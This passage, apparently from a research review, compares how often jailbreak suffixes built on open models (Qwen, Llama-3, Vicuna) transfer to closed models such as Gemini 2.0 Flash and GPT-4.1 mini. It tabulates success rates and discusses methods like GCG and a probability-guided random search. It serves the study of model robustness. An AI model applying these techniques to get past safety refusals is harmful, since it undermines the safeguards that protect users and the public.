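Du and colleagues also tested TransferAttack strings from undefended open models on three closed models: Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (generally available from February 2025), and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini (released in April 2025) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023). The table gives the success rates from their 2026 paper, in per cent.

| Source model | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
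|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 22 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 11 | 14 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The rates are low, and they may overstate the strings' effect because the comparison has no baseline for plain requests. The choice of source model made a large difference, especially on Gemini, where strings from Qwen and Llama-3 succeeded on about 20 times as many requests as those from Vicuna.

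Yang and colleagues had reported a rate of 72.2% on GPT-3.5 with Llama-3-8B as the source, far above the 14% here. The two papers used different requests and judges, which probably lowered the later rates. But the rate fell only from 58.8% to 47% on the open model Yi and hardly changed on Gemma-7B, so changes to the GPT-3.5 service may account for some of the drop, though the attack settings also differed.

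Lookahead-GCG's closed-model average of 34.03% is higher, but the models it covers are unnamed, so it can't show whether transfer is improving on recent models. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are smaller, cheaper models in their families, so the rates measured on them may not apply to larger models released at the same time, or to later ones.

Other kinds of attack have reached newer systems. The image attack by Zhang, Hu and colleagues targeted GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the attacker first had to query the targets. Those results don't show whether a text suffix built entirely on another model would work on either system. Prose attacks differ from both because they don't depend on an unusual token string still working on a different model.

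Success rates can differ widely between methods on the same model. In Du and colleagues' tests on undefended Qwen-2.5-7B, GCG succeeded on 28% of requests, while JSAA, a random search guided by the target's own output probabilities, succeeded on 94%. A high jailbreak rate on a recent model is therefore not by itself evidence of transfer.
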